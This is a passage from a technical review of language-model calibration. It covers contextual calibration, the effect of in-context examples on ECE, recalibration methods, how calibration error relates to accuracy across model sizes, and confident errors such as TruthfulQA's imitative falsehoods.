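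Suppose a real review gets 55% Positive and 45% Negative with the same prompt:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Ratio | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| Ratio, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The answer changes from Positive to Negative. With two labels, the correction means choosing Positive only when its probability is above 61.8%, instead of above 50%. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that several later corrections also move this threshold and differ only in how they choose it. For another SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was most accurate, at 94%, with a threshold of 68%. The model had ranked the reviews well, but all its probabilities for Positive were too high.

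With four examples, the correction raised the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy on AGNews from 43.3% to 71.1% and the largest model's from 61.0% to 85.9%. On SST-2, it raised the smallest model's accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9% but the largest model's only from 93.6% to 94.3%. It also raised GPT-2's average accuracy on most tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that it made GPT-2's accuracy more stable, but *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) found that it did not reduce GPT-2's variance and worked less well with many labels.

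The correction can also lower accuracy. *RBCorr* applied it to the 8-billion-parameter base Llama 3.1 model, with two examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose by 6.6 to 11.8 points on yes/no questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it fell by 9.5 to 14 points on MMLU. The model had been choosing the four answer letters fairly evenly before the correction, and much less evenly after it. The model's answer to "N/A" was evidently a poor measure of its bias on real exam questions. A correction based on its average output for real questions changed MMLU accuracy by less than one point.

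Such corrections rarely transfer to a different prompt format or model. *RBCorr* found that its own correction kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of such transfers. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further problem with labels of several tokens, a bias related to label length that corrections designed for single tokens do not fully address.

### Why this "calibration" is a different thing

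Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration, using "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a voltage meter before use. They explicitly distinguish this from matching confidence to accuracy, and they judge the method by its accuracy. A paper may therefore report better results after "calibration" in this sense without measuring ECE.

The correction can make ECE worse. Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, give the example of a model that rates a review 70% Positive and an empty text 30% Positive. Dividing by the empty-text probabilities and rescaling raises the 70% to 84% without changing the predicted label. This is right if the prompt shifts the model's ratings toward Negative as strongly for every review as for the empty text. If the shift is weaker for real reviews, 84% is too high.

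Xu and colleagues tested nine base models with 0.7 to 13 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA families, on 13 classification tasks. Dividing each answer's probability by the probability the model gave it for an empty text led to higher calibration error than leaving the probabilities unchanged. Dhar and colleagues found a similar effect in Phi-4-mini, a post-trained model from Microsoft. A related correction, which estimates the bias from the examples themselves, raised the model's average ECE from 0.257 to 0.278.

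### Repeating one example

A prompt with more examples is also longer, so length alone might account for some of their effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this on SST-2 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They compared prompts containing distinct examples with prompts that repeated a single review and its label, and with prompts that repeated the review's text but gave the label only once, at the end.

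| Prompt | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 74.0%, 0.098 | 87.7%, 0.132 | 91.7%, 0.108 | 95.4%, 0.064 |
| Review and label repeated | 74.0%, 0.098 | 69.3%, 0.155 | 80.1%, 0.117 | 82.0%, 0.111 |
| Only the review repeated | 74.0%, 0.098 | 66.8%, 0.208 | 65.7%, 0.220 | 60.7%, 0.219 |

*Accuracy, then ECE*

Repeating one labeled review eight times in the prompt made the model less accurate and worse calibrated than a single example did. A longer prompt therefore doesn't improve calibration by itself, so the benefit of eight distinct examples must come from what they contain.

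The bottom row exaggerates the contrast, though, because a text repeated eight times before its label no longer looks like a series of solved examples. The middle row is a fairer comparison because it keeps that format. Eight copies of one labelled review contain no more evidence about the task than one copy, which fits the small change in ECE, from 0.098 to 0.111. But accuracy rose by 8 points, so repetition had some effect, perhaps by making the format clearer.

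Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of varied reviews, because the repeated example has only one of the two labels, while eight random examples almost always include both. Repeating one Positive and one Negative review four times each would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the missing label.

### Recalibrating few-shot predictions

If examples made a model equally overconfident everywhere, a single adjustment would fix it. Zhang and colleagues tested two corrections on the 7-billion-parameter base model of Llama 2. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number. Scaling-binning fits a curve to the model's outputs, sorts the results into ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and replaces each result with the average in its bin. Both methods need labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt.

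| Task | No correction | One temperature | One temperature per prompt | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.007 |
| CB | 0.316 | 0.357 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
| RTE | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| AGNews | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.009 |

*ECE with one example in the prompt*

A single temperature helped little and sometimes made the error worse. Scaling-binning brought the ECE below 0.1 in 52 of the 72 combinations of task, number of examples and fitting method. All 20 exceptions were on CB and RTE. CB's tiny test set may make a much lower ECE impossible. The uncorrected AGNews error is higher here than the 0.037 reported for this model elsewhere in the same paper, so it is safer to compare results within the table than with results from outside it.

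The failure of temperature scaling suggests that the model's confidence is not off by the same factor everywhere. A label bias would produce such a pattern. Suppose half of the reviews are 80% likely to be Positive and the other half 80% likely to be Negative, and the prompt doubles the odds of Positive:

| | True probability of the likelier label | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that are probably Positive | 80% | 89% |
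| Reviews that are probably Negative | 80% | 67% |

The model is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second, with an ECE of 0.11. Changing the temperature moves both confidences in the same direction, so lowering the 89% also lowers the 67%, and no temperature brings the ECE below about 0.09. In this idealized case, dividing out an accurate measure of the label bias would halve the odds of Positive, making both confidences 80% and the ECE zero.

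Fitting a separate temperature to each prompt usually worked better than using one for all prompts, particularly on RTE, so part of the calibration error must depend on which examples the prompt contains.

The success of scaling-binning is harder to interpret. The method fits a curve and then averages the curve's values within each bin, which can't correct a curve that is wrong throughout a bin. The curve was probably more flexible than a single temperature, for instance because it could shift confidences as well as stretch them.

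Temperature scaling worked much better for Dhar and colleagues. They fitted one temperature per prompt, using only the examples in that prompt, and cut Phi-4-mini's average ECE from 0.257 to 0.091. The difference may be because post-trained models tend to be consistently overconfident, which a temperature can correct.

### Order, choice and several prompts

Later work confirms that order matters, though its typical effect is smaller than the extremes in GPT-3 suggest. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, mostly on open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 percentage points when the same examples were reordered and 2.25 when they were replaced. Smaller models varied slightly more. About 250 labelled questions were enough to find a good order, but the best order for one set of maths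 problems was no better than average on another. The researchers measured only accuracy, so these results don't show how much order affects ECE.

Base models may be sensitive to the order of examples partly because they process text from left to right and can't use a later example when processing an earlier one. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that such models are more sensitive to order than prefix models, which can relate every part of the prompt to every other part.

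Xu and colleagues improved calibration by choosing the order of the examples. They sampled 24 orders of the same eight examples and kept the four for which the model's answer probabilities for an empty text were closest to an even split. This lowered ECE in their base models and required no labelled data beyond the examples. The method avoids the prompts that distort the probabilities most and leaves the probabilities themselves unchanged, whereas dividing out the bias adjusts them.

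Choosing examples that resemble the question also improves calibration, at least in post-trained models. In Dhar's tests, it reduced Phi-4-mini's average ECE from 0.257 to 0.183. Averaging the model's probabilities over five orderings of randomly chosen examples reduced it to 0.214, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.141.

Averaging across prompts lowers confidence when their predictions differ. If a model assigns Positive a probability of 95% with one prompt and 15% with another, the average is 55%. Cheng and colleagues used a similar method on chat versions of Llama, placing the text to be classified alongside various unlabelled texts and averaging the resulting probabilities. ECE fell sharply as they added more prompts, while accuracy improved less.

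Averaging the predictions from several prompts cannot produce higher confidence than the mean confidence of the separate predictions. Averaging therefore suits overconfident models, but it can make an underconfident model's calibration worse unless accuracy stays the same and the predictions agree. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA was underconfident on SST-2 with one example, so averaging would not have closed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the prompts share, such as a preference for common words.

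## Are the calibration gains only accuracy gains in disguise?

Some of the calibration gains are only accuracy gains. When models state their confidence in words, calibration error falls with size mainly because accuracy rises toward a level of confidence that hardly changes. By contrast, base models' confidence, measured by their probabilities, follows their accuracy on open-ended questions. On MMLU, one base model family's calibration error fell with size while its accuracy stayed flat, but that accuracy was close to chance. Settling the question would require comparing small and large base models on questions with lettered answer choices at an equal accuracy well above chance, which none of these studies does.

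### The ceiling on overconfidence

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence can't exceed 1, so

ECE = average confidence − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy.

This upper limit drops as accuracy rises. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, so their calibration error could fall even if they were no better at judging their own answers.

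| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Highest possible ECE | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Share of the ceiling | 75% | 67% |

The ECE falls by two thirds, but its share of the ceiling set by the error rate falls only from 75% to 67%. The smaller model is wrong 40% of the time, while its confidence implies an error rate of 10%, a quarter of the actual rate. The larger model is wrong 15% of the time, and its confidence implies 5%, a third of the actual rate. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore comes from the larger model giving fewer wrong answers.

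Comparing odds is a reasonable alternative to dividing by the ceiling. The smaller model's confidence corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 when its accuracy justifies 1.5 to 1, so its odds are six times too high. The larger model's odds are 19 to 1 instead of 5.7 to 1, or about 3.4 times too high, which looks like a considerable improvement. The two corrections give different results because they define "equally overconfident" differently for models of different accuracy. If the models were equally accurate, both corrections would always rank them in the same order of overconfidence.

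The ceiling also matters only for models that are fairly close to it. An ECE of 0.02 at 60% accuracy is 5% of the ceiling, so something else must be keeping the ECE low. The ceiling also doesn't apply to underconfident models. As Nakkiran and colleagues point out, a model can always answer correctly and still be badly calibrated. If its confidence were always 40%, its ECE would be 0.60.

### Splitting the Brier score

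The Brier score combines calibration with resolution, and a standard formula separates them. Using the same bins as the ECE, and writing "overall" for accuracy on the whole test,

Brier = Σ (n_m / N) × (confidence_m − accuracy_m)²
− Σ (n_m / N) × (accuracy_m − overall)²
+ overall × (1 − overall).

The first line is calibration error, with the gaps squared. The second is resolution, which lowers the score when some bins are much more accurate than others. The third is base uncertainty, the score a model would get if its confidence in every answer equaled its overall accuracy. The split is exact if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence.

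In the first section's example, 45 of the 60 answers given at 0.9 confidence were right, as were 20 of the 40 given at 0.5. The calibration error is 0.0135, the resolution is 0.015 and the base uncertainty is 0.2275, so the Brier score is 0.0135 − 0.015 + 0.2275 = 0.226.

The three models below all have an ECE of zero.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
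|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives each of four options 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| gives every answer 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| gives half its answers 90%, half 30% | 60% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The first model, which also appears in the first section, is perfectly calibrated but useless. The third is as accurate as the second, but a user can tell from its confidence which answers to check.

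The second model has a worse Brier score than the first even though it gets more than twice as many questions right. Base uncertainty is highest at 50% accuracy, so the Brier score also depends on accuracy. As accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, base uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.1275, which improves the Brier score by 0.1125 even if calibration and resolution stay the same. A Brier score that improves with model size may therefore reflect only higher accuracy, as an improving ECE may, and readers can't tell unless the researchers report base uncertainty, calibration and resolution separately.

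### Confidence stated in words

The calibration gains are only accuracy gains for at least one kind of confidence, the confidence a model states in its output. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested models of several sizes on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA. In every family, accuracy rose with size, and ECE fell as accuracy rose. But the median stated confidence hardly changed with size, and it was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. ECE fell because the larger models were right more often.

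A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.50 when it is right 40% of the time, 0.20 at 70%, and zero at 90%. If its accuracy rose further, it would become underconfident. Its confidence matches its accuracy at 90% only by coincidence, and the match disappears on harder questions. In the same study, the best temperature for correcting the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 0.97 on ARC, almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

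In *BAS*, a broader study of stated confidence, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for an answer and a confidence on SimpleQA (hard factual questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). Larger and more accurate models tended to have lower calibration error, though with many exceptions. All 12 had post-training, so the results serve only as a contrast to base models.

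Comparing the calibration errors with their maximum possible values leads to a different conclusion. The study includes three sizes of Mistral. If these models were overconfident at every confidence level, as seems likely on these two tests, each model's average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

| Mistral model and test | Accuracy | ECE | Share of the ceiling | Implied average confidence |
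|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, SimpleQA | 10.9% | 0.826 | 93% | 93.5% |
| Medium, SimpleQA | 20.2% | 0.688 | 86% | 89.0% |
| Large, SimpleQA | 28.7% | 0.642 | 90% | 92.9% |
| Small, AIME | 5.0% | 0.625 | 66% | 67.5% |
| Medium, AIME | 30.0% | 0.548 | 78% | 84.8% |
| Large, AIME | 43.3% | 0.440 | 78% | 87.3% |

On SimpleQA, the large model's ECE is 18.4 percentage points lower than the small model's and its accuracy is 17.8 points higher, so accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On AIME, ECE also falls, but its share of the ceiling rises, and the implied confidence rises by about 20 points. The AIME figures are rough because the accuracies match multiples of 1/60, which suggests only 60 problems. On MedQA, the large model is less accurate than the small one (75.3% against 80.0%), and their calibration errors are almost the same.

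Wu and colleagues propose their own score, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), because ECE says little about rare, very confident mistakes. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t. An accepted answer earns 1 point if it is right and costs t / (1 − t) points if it is wrong, so a user with a threshold of 0.9 treats a mistake as nine times as bad as a right answer is good. A rejected answer earns nothing. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, an answer with confidence s earns

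s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer loses 1.40 points at 90% confidence and 3.62 at 99%. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and the medium Mistral model have almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688), but Llama scores −2.97 and Mistral −1.26 because Llama gave nearly full confidence to more of its wrong answers.

BAS can't separate calibration from accuracy either. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer the same confidence would score 0.23 at 60% accuracy and 0.57 at 85%. BAS is still useful for checking what recalibration achieves. When Wu and colleagues corrected Llama 3.3's stated confidence with a curve fitted on other SimpleQA questions, its ECE fell from 0.681 to 0.015 and its BAS rose to about 0.02. The model would also have scored about 0.02 if it had stated its accuracy, 19.4%, as its confidence in every answer, so the corrected confidence was well calibrated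 but little more informative than a constant.

### Pythia and BIG Bench

The probabilities of base models provide some evidence that the calibration gains are not only accuracy gains. As an earlier section described, Pythia's ECE on MMLU fell with model size while accuracy stayed near chance. At about 25% accuracy, the highest possible ECE is about 0.75 for every size, so a falling maximum can't explain the improvement. The calibration gain was real, though it may have come only from weaker preferences for particular answer letters.

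Kadavath and colleagues plotted the ECE of each BIG Bench task against its accuracy and found no noticeable correlation. They first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1, which turns 62.5% on a four-option task into 0.5.

This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion. If a model had the same high confidence on every task, its calibration error would be much larger on hard tasks than on easy ones. Its confidence must therefore vary at least roughly with task difficulty.

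But a comparison across tasks can't show why ECE falls across sizes. Suppose two models take the same two tests:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 60% right, ECE 0.12 | 80% right, ECE 0.06 |
| Hard task | 40% right, ECE 0.12 | 60% right, ECE 0.06 |

Each model has the same ECE on both tasks, so plotting ECE against accuracy across tasks for either model would show no correlation. Yet on each task, the more accurate model has half the ECE of the other, with accuracy 20 points higher. On the easy task, ECE is 30% of the ceiling for both models, so higher accuracy could explain the whole improvement on that task.

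BIG Bench tasks also differ in ways that could hide a correlation. Some have few questions, which inflates their ECE, and the number and similarity of answer options vary between tasks. A better comparison would test different models on the same questions.

### More than 650 evaluations on four sets of questions

Nakkiran and colleagues made that comparison for open-ended questions. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, including more than two dozen base models. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

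The researchers put five solved examples in every prompt, using one of the three answer styles from their Qwen2.5 test. They used written reasoning only for the mathematics questions. Some models, especially Qwen, reasoned even when the examples gave only a short answer, so the researchers discarded overly long responses to those prompts. They sampled 50 responses to each question and ran over 650 evaluations, counting base and instruction-tuned versions and all the answer styles.

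For each set of questions, they plotted calibration error against accuracy, with one point per model. They drew the ceiling as a dashed line on the charts for overconfident models.

| Models and answer styles | Relation between accuracy and calibration error |
|---|---|
| Base models answering directly | no correlation |
| Mostly overconfident combinations | little beyond what the ceiling imposes |
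| Mostly underconfident combinations | little, except that error tends to fall near perfect accuracy |

The second and third rows contain instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned before answering. The most accurate of the overconfident models can't have a large calibration error, because the ceiling on that error falls as accuracy rises. A chart of such models could therefore show calibration improving with capability when only the ceiling has fallen. Nakkiran and colleagues are unsure whether the improvement near perfect accuracy in the third row is robust.

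The first row is the best evidence against the suspicion that the calibration gains are only accuracy gains. Nearly all of these base models had low calibration error, and a model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than that error. If a small model is right 20% of the time and a large one 70%, each with an error of at most 0.05, the small model's average confidence is at most 25% and the large model's is at least 65%. Confidence rises with accuracy in these models, whereas the stated confidence in the previous examples stayed high regardless of accuracy.

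The lack of correlation also fits the argument from local loss optimality, in which size plays no role. But this lack of correlation does not show that the calibration improvements seen elsewhere were more than accuracy gains, because calibration improved little on these questions.

Their charts use accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish the amount of training data and compute. This works for testing whether accuracy drives calibration, but it tests the effect of size less well. A small model trained mainly on mathematics, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, may outscore a much larger general model on GSM8K and so appear further along the chart. All the prompts had five examples, so the results also can't show whether the correlation would appear without them.

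Sampling slightly inflates measured confidence. If a model spread its probability evenly over 100 answers, each would have a true probability of 1%, but the most common answer among 50 samples would typically appear three times, giving a measured confidence of 6%. This makes the weakest models look slightly overconfident and should create a small correlation between higher accuracy and lower calibration error. The researchers found no such correlation, so this inflation can't explain their result.

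### Which part of the loss improves with size?

Training lowers the log loss, also called cross-entropy, so another approach is to measure which part of that loss falls as models grow. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into three parts and measures each in 32 models whose sizes span five orders of magnitude.

The split starts from the rank of the correct token, which is first if the model gave it the highest probability, second if one other token scored higher, and so on. Let p_r be the share of positions where the correct token has rank r, and let Q_r be the typical probability the model gave it there (the geometric mean). Let C be the sum of the Q_r over all ranks, and q_r = Q_r / C. Then

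log loss = −Σ p_r ln p_r + Σ p_r ln(p_r / q_r) − ln C.

Yan and colleagues call the three parts error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence. Error-entropy depends only on where the model ranks the correct token, so it falls when that token is more consistently near the top. Self-alignment is the KL divergence between how often each rank occurs and how much probability the model typically gives the correct token at that rank.

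If the correct token ranks first in 60% of positions, with a typical probability of 0.5, and second in the other 40%, with a typical probability of 0.2, then C is 0.7. The three parts are 0.67, 0.03 and 0.36, which add up to the log loss of 1.06 nats.

The researchers plotted each part against model size on logarithmic scales and scored how well a straight line fitted, with 1 being a perfect fit.

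| Part | Wikipedia | C4 (web text) | GitHub (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log loss | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Error-entropy | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Self-alignment | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Confidence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

*Fit across all 32 models*

They conclude that only error-entropy truly scales. Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models but less in large ones. The conclusion is less secure within a single model family. For Pythia, the confidence part fits a straight line fairly well, with fits of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.70 on the three kinds of text. Some of the scatter across all 32 models may therefore come from differences between families.

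It would be easy to read this as proof that size improves accuracy and leaves calibration alone, but the "confidence" part does not measure calibration. Three imaginary models that choose between only two tokens show the difference:

| Probabilities given | How often the top token is right | Calibrated? | Self-alignment | ln C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 60% and 40% | 60% | yes | 0 | 0 |
| always 80% and 20% | 60% | no | 0.105 | 0 |
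| half the time 90% and 10%, half 60% and 40% | 90% and 60% | yes | 0.003 | 0.066 |

The first two models have the same confidence part, although the second is overconfident by 20 points. The first and third are both perfectly calibrated, but their confidence parts differ. The second model's miscalibration shows up in self-alignment. Self-alignment tracks calibration more closely than the confidence part does, but it is not quite zero for the third model, even though that model is calibrated.

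Yan and colleagues found that self-alignment did not improve with model size and tended to get slightly worse. This agrees with earlier evidence that base models of every size are nearly calibrated on ordinary text. We can't infer from this result what happens on exam questions.

### Comparisons at equal accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that larger differences in accuracy between two models go with larger differences in their raw calibration scores, and it proposes three ways of comparing models that control for accuracy. Under these controls, one model's advantage in calibration often shrank, and often the ranking reversed, so that the model with the better raw score was less well calibrated. This happened in comparisons between model sizes and between models with and without extended reasoning. The reversals show that raw scores can be misleading, but they don't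 establish that the scores were misleading about the improvement in Kadavath's base models.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) equalized accuracy by keeping only the questions on which three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters gave the same answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this left each model with 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones, an accuracy of 54.3%. The Brier score got worse with each increase in size. Base uncertainty was the same for all three models (0.248), so the larger ones must have had worse calibration, worse resolution or both.

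The result is weak evidence about the effect of size, because with only three models, other differences between them could explain it. The paper calls them base models to distinguish them from versions trained further for the study, so they may already have had post-training. The choice of questions is also biased against the larger models. A question was dropped if a large model got it right and a small one got it wrong, but kept if both got it wrong. The remaining questions therefore overrepresent the large model's mistakes.

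Selecting questions by whether the model answered them correctly can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. To match a weaker model's accuracy of 60%, a researcher discards 500 of the right answers, leaving 300 right and 200 wrong. The model's confidence on the remaining answers is still 80%, so its ECE on them is 0.20.

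### A test that would decide the matter

The test needs base models of different sizes that are equally accurate, and well above chance, on the same questions, and those questions must not be selected using the models' answers. Saved checkpoints make this possible, because a large model reaches a small model's final accuracy partway through training. The two Olmo 3 models discussed earlier are suitable, since the larger one was about as accurate on trivia after a fifth of its training as the smaller one was at the end. The test should also include lettered exam questions, since calibration on those seems to improve most with size. About 4,000 questions should be enough to detect a difference of three percentage points, and averaging several neighbouring checkpoints would reduce chance variation.

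The simplest measurement is average confidence. If two overconfident models have the same accuracy, they have the same maximum possible ECE, and the difference in their ECE equals the difference in their average confidence.

A second measure would guard against errors caused by the choice of bins. It is the saving in log loss that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured on ordinary text by correcting a model's probabilities. They show that

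expected loss saved = calibration error − error left after the correction,

where both errors are KL divergences. The saving can therefore only understate the calibration error on average, while sampling noise usually inflates a binned ECE. If both measures favoured the same model, the result would be much harder to attribute to the method.

Resolution has to be measured separately, and AUROC would be enough if the models were equally accurate. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a measure from the psychology of perception for models that differ in accuracy. It is the skill an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness, divided by the model's actual skill at answering. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the model's skill allows.

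*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives a reason to separate this from accuracy, using a related measure of how much information a model's confidence carries about whether its answers are correct. When the researchers dropped the less confident half of each model's answers, models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But their accuracy on the remaining answers depended mainly on their original accuracy.

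| Calibration error at equal accuracy | What it would mean for the gains with size |
|---|---|
| the same in both models | they were accuracy gains |
| lower in the larger model | size improves calibration beyond accuracy |
| higher in the larger model | rising accuracy hid a loss of calibration |

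## When do larger models put more confidence in wrong answers?

A model's average confidence in its wrong answers can rise as it grows, even if it stays perfectly calibrated. A more accurate model is confident more often, and some of its confident answers will still be wrong. Calibration has worsened only if confident answers are wrong more often than their confidence implies. Large base models are overconfident in this way when a falsehood is common in text or the prompt points toward a wrong answer. There is much less evidence that this overconfidence generally increases with size.

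### Confident errors from a calibrated model

Suppose a small model and a larger one are both perfectly calibrated. The small model answers every question with 30% confidence, while the larger one answers half the questions with 90% confidence and the other half with 50%.

| Per 100 questions | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong answers with 90% confidence | 0 | 5 |
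| Average confidence in wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The larger model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but one in six of them comes with 90% confidence.

In a calibrated model, an answer with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c. The average confidence in wrong answers is therefore

E[c(1 − c)] / E[1 − c],

where E is the average over all answers. For the larger model, this is 0.17 / 0.30 = 0.57. The formula can also be written as

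accuracy − (variance of c) / (1 − accuracy).

In a calibrated model, the variance of c is the resolution term from the Brier score, so at any given accuracy, better resolution means lower average confidence in wrong answers. For example, a calibrated model could put 100% confidence in 60% of its answers and 25% in the rest. Like the small model, it would be right 70% of the time, but it would have only 25% confidence in each of its mistakes, less than the small model has in its mistakes.

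The rewritten formula also gives a test for overconfidence. A calibrated model's average confidence in its wrong answers can't exceed its accuracy, so a model that exceeds this limit is overconfident. The share of wrong answers that have high confidence doesn't test calibration. In the example, 17% of the larger model's wrong answers have 90% confidence, but the model is still calibrated at that level because 10% of its answers with 90% confidence are wrong.

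### LLaMA's confident mistakes

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang et al.) reports that a larger share of LLaMA's wrong answers are confident when the model is larger or is given more in-context examples. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning questions and counted the wrong answers above various confidence thresholds.

One CommonsenseQA question asks what a curious person who is blind and paralyzed would do. The correct option is "analyse". The 7-billion-parameter model chose "go somewhere" with 50% confidence, and the 13-billion-parameter model chose "hear news" with 87%. The 30-billion-parameter model chose "go somewhere" with 97%, after reasoning that a blind person can't hear the news.

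A calibrated model could also produce this pattern, so the finding alone doesn't show miscalibration. The sample is also small, since 100 questions yield only about 36 mistakes at the largest model's accuracy of about 64%. The share of those mistakes made with high confidence therefore has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points.

The calibration errors in the same paper are better evidence. With four examples, nearly all of the largest model's confidences on CommonsenseQA were above 80%. A calibrated model would get at most about 20% of such answers wrong, but this one got 36% wrong.

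| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | Minimum average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 0.232 | 82% | 56% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 0.290 | 90% | 74% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 0.253 | 93% | 78% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 0.283 | 93% | 79% |

*LLaMA, 30 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA*

The last two columns assume that the model was overconfident at every confidence level, which matches the paper's description of its reasoning results. The minimum is the average confidence the wrong answers would have if every right answer had 100% confidence. It equals the ECE divided by the error rate, which the previous section called the "share of the ceiling". With two or more examples, this minimum is higher than the model's accuracy, whereas a calibrated model's average confidence in its wrong answers can't exceed its accuracy. Between one and four examples,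 confidence rose by about 11 points and accuracy by less than 6, so more examples made the model more overconfident on this task.

The evidence on size is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that larger models had lower calibration error on every reasoning task except OpenBookQA, where it rose with size, but elsewhere in the paper they suggest that it may fall with size on that task too. With four examples, the smallest and largest models had the same average ECE over all eight tasks, although the largest was more accurate. This ECE was about 40% of its maximum for the smallest model and about 60% for the largest. This suggests that overconfidence may have grown with size, but the averages include tasks on which the models were underconfident.

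These confidences also reflect how well the answer agrees with the reasoning before it, and a larger model may just follow its reasoning more closely, whether or not that reasoning is correct. The results provide little evidence about models that answer without reasoning first.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

Some wrong answers become more likely because a model has learned its training text better. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the model's training text. If 80% of the texts that describe what happens when you smash a mirror mention seven years of bad luck, a model that predicted text perfectly would give that answer a probability of 80%. On a test made up only of such questions, it would get every answer wrong and have an ECE of 0.80.

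Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, covering subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested several sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J (an open family similar to GPT-3) and UnifiedQA, which is fine-tuned. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller.

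Part of this difference comes from the definition of truthfulness, which counts any answer without a false claim as truthful. When asked about the mirror, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model began its answer by defining a mirror as a piece of glass that reflects light, which counted as true but was uninformative. The 175-billion-parameter model gave the false answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to make false claims.

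A multiple-choice version avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each true and false reference answer, rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, and used the total for the true answers as the score. Larger models did worse on this version too, and most scored below chance. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one. This score falls only when probability moves from true answers to false ones, so it comes closer to measuring confidence in falsehoods.

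The wording of the questions does not seem to explain why larger models did worse. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. But the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones when the researchers rephrased the original questions.

The choice of questions is a more serious concern, because the researchers dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. This filter produced 437 of the 817 questions. As the previous section showed, discarding a model's right answers can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. But GPT-Neo/J, which the researchers had not used to filter the questions, showed the same trend, so the filter can't fully explain it.

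Kadavath and colleagues found no such decline with size when the prompt listed the options with letters. The original multiple-choice version measured the probability the model gave each option as a reply to the question, without showing it the options together. A prompt that lists a superstition beside a plain fact looks more like a quiz, where the fact is usually the right answer. This could explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

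### Tasks designed to mislead larger models

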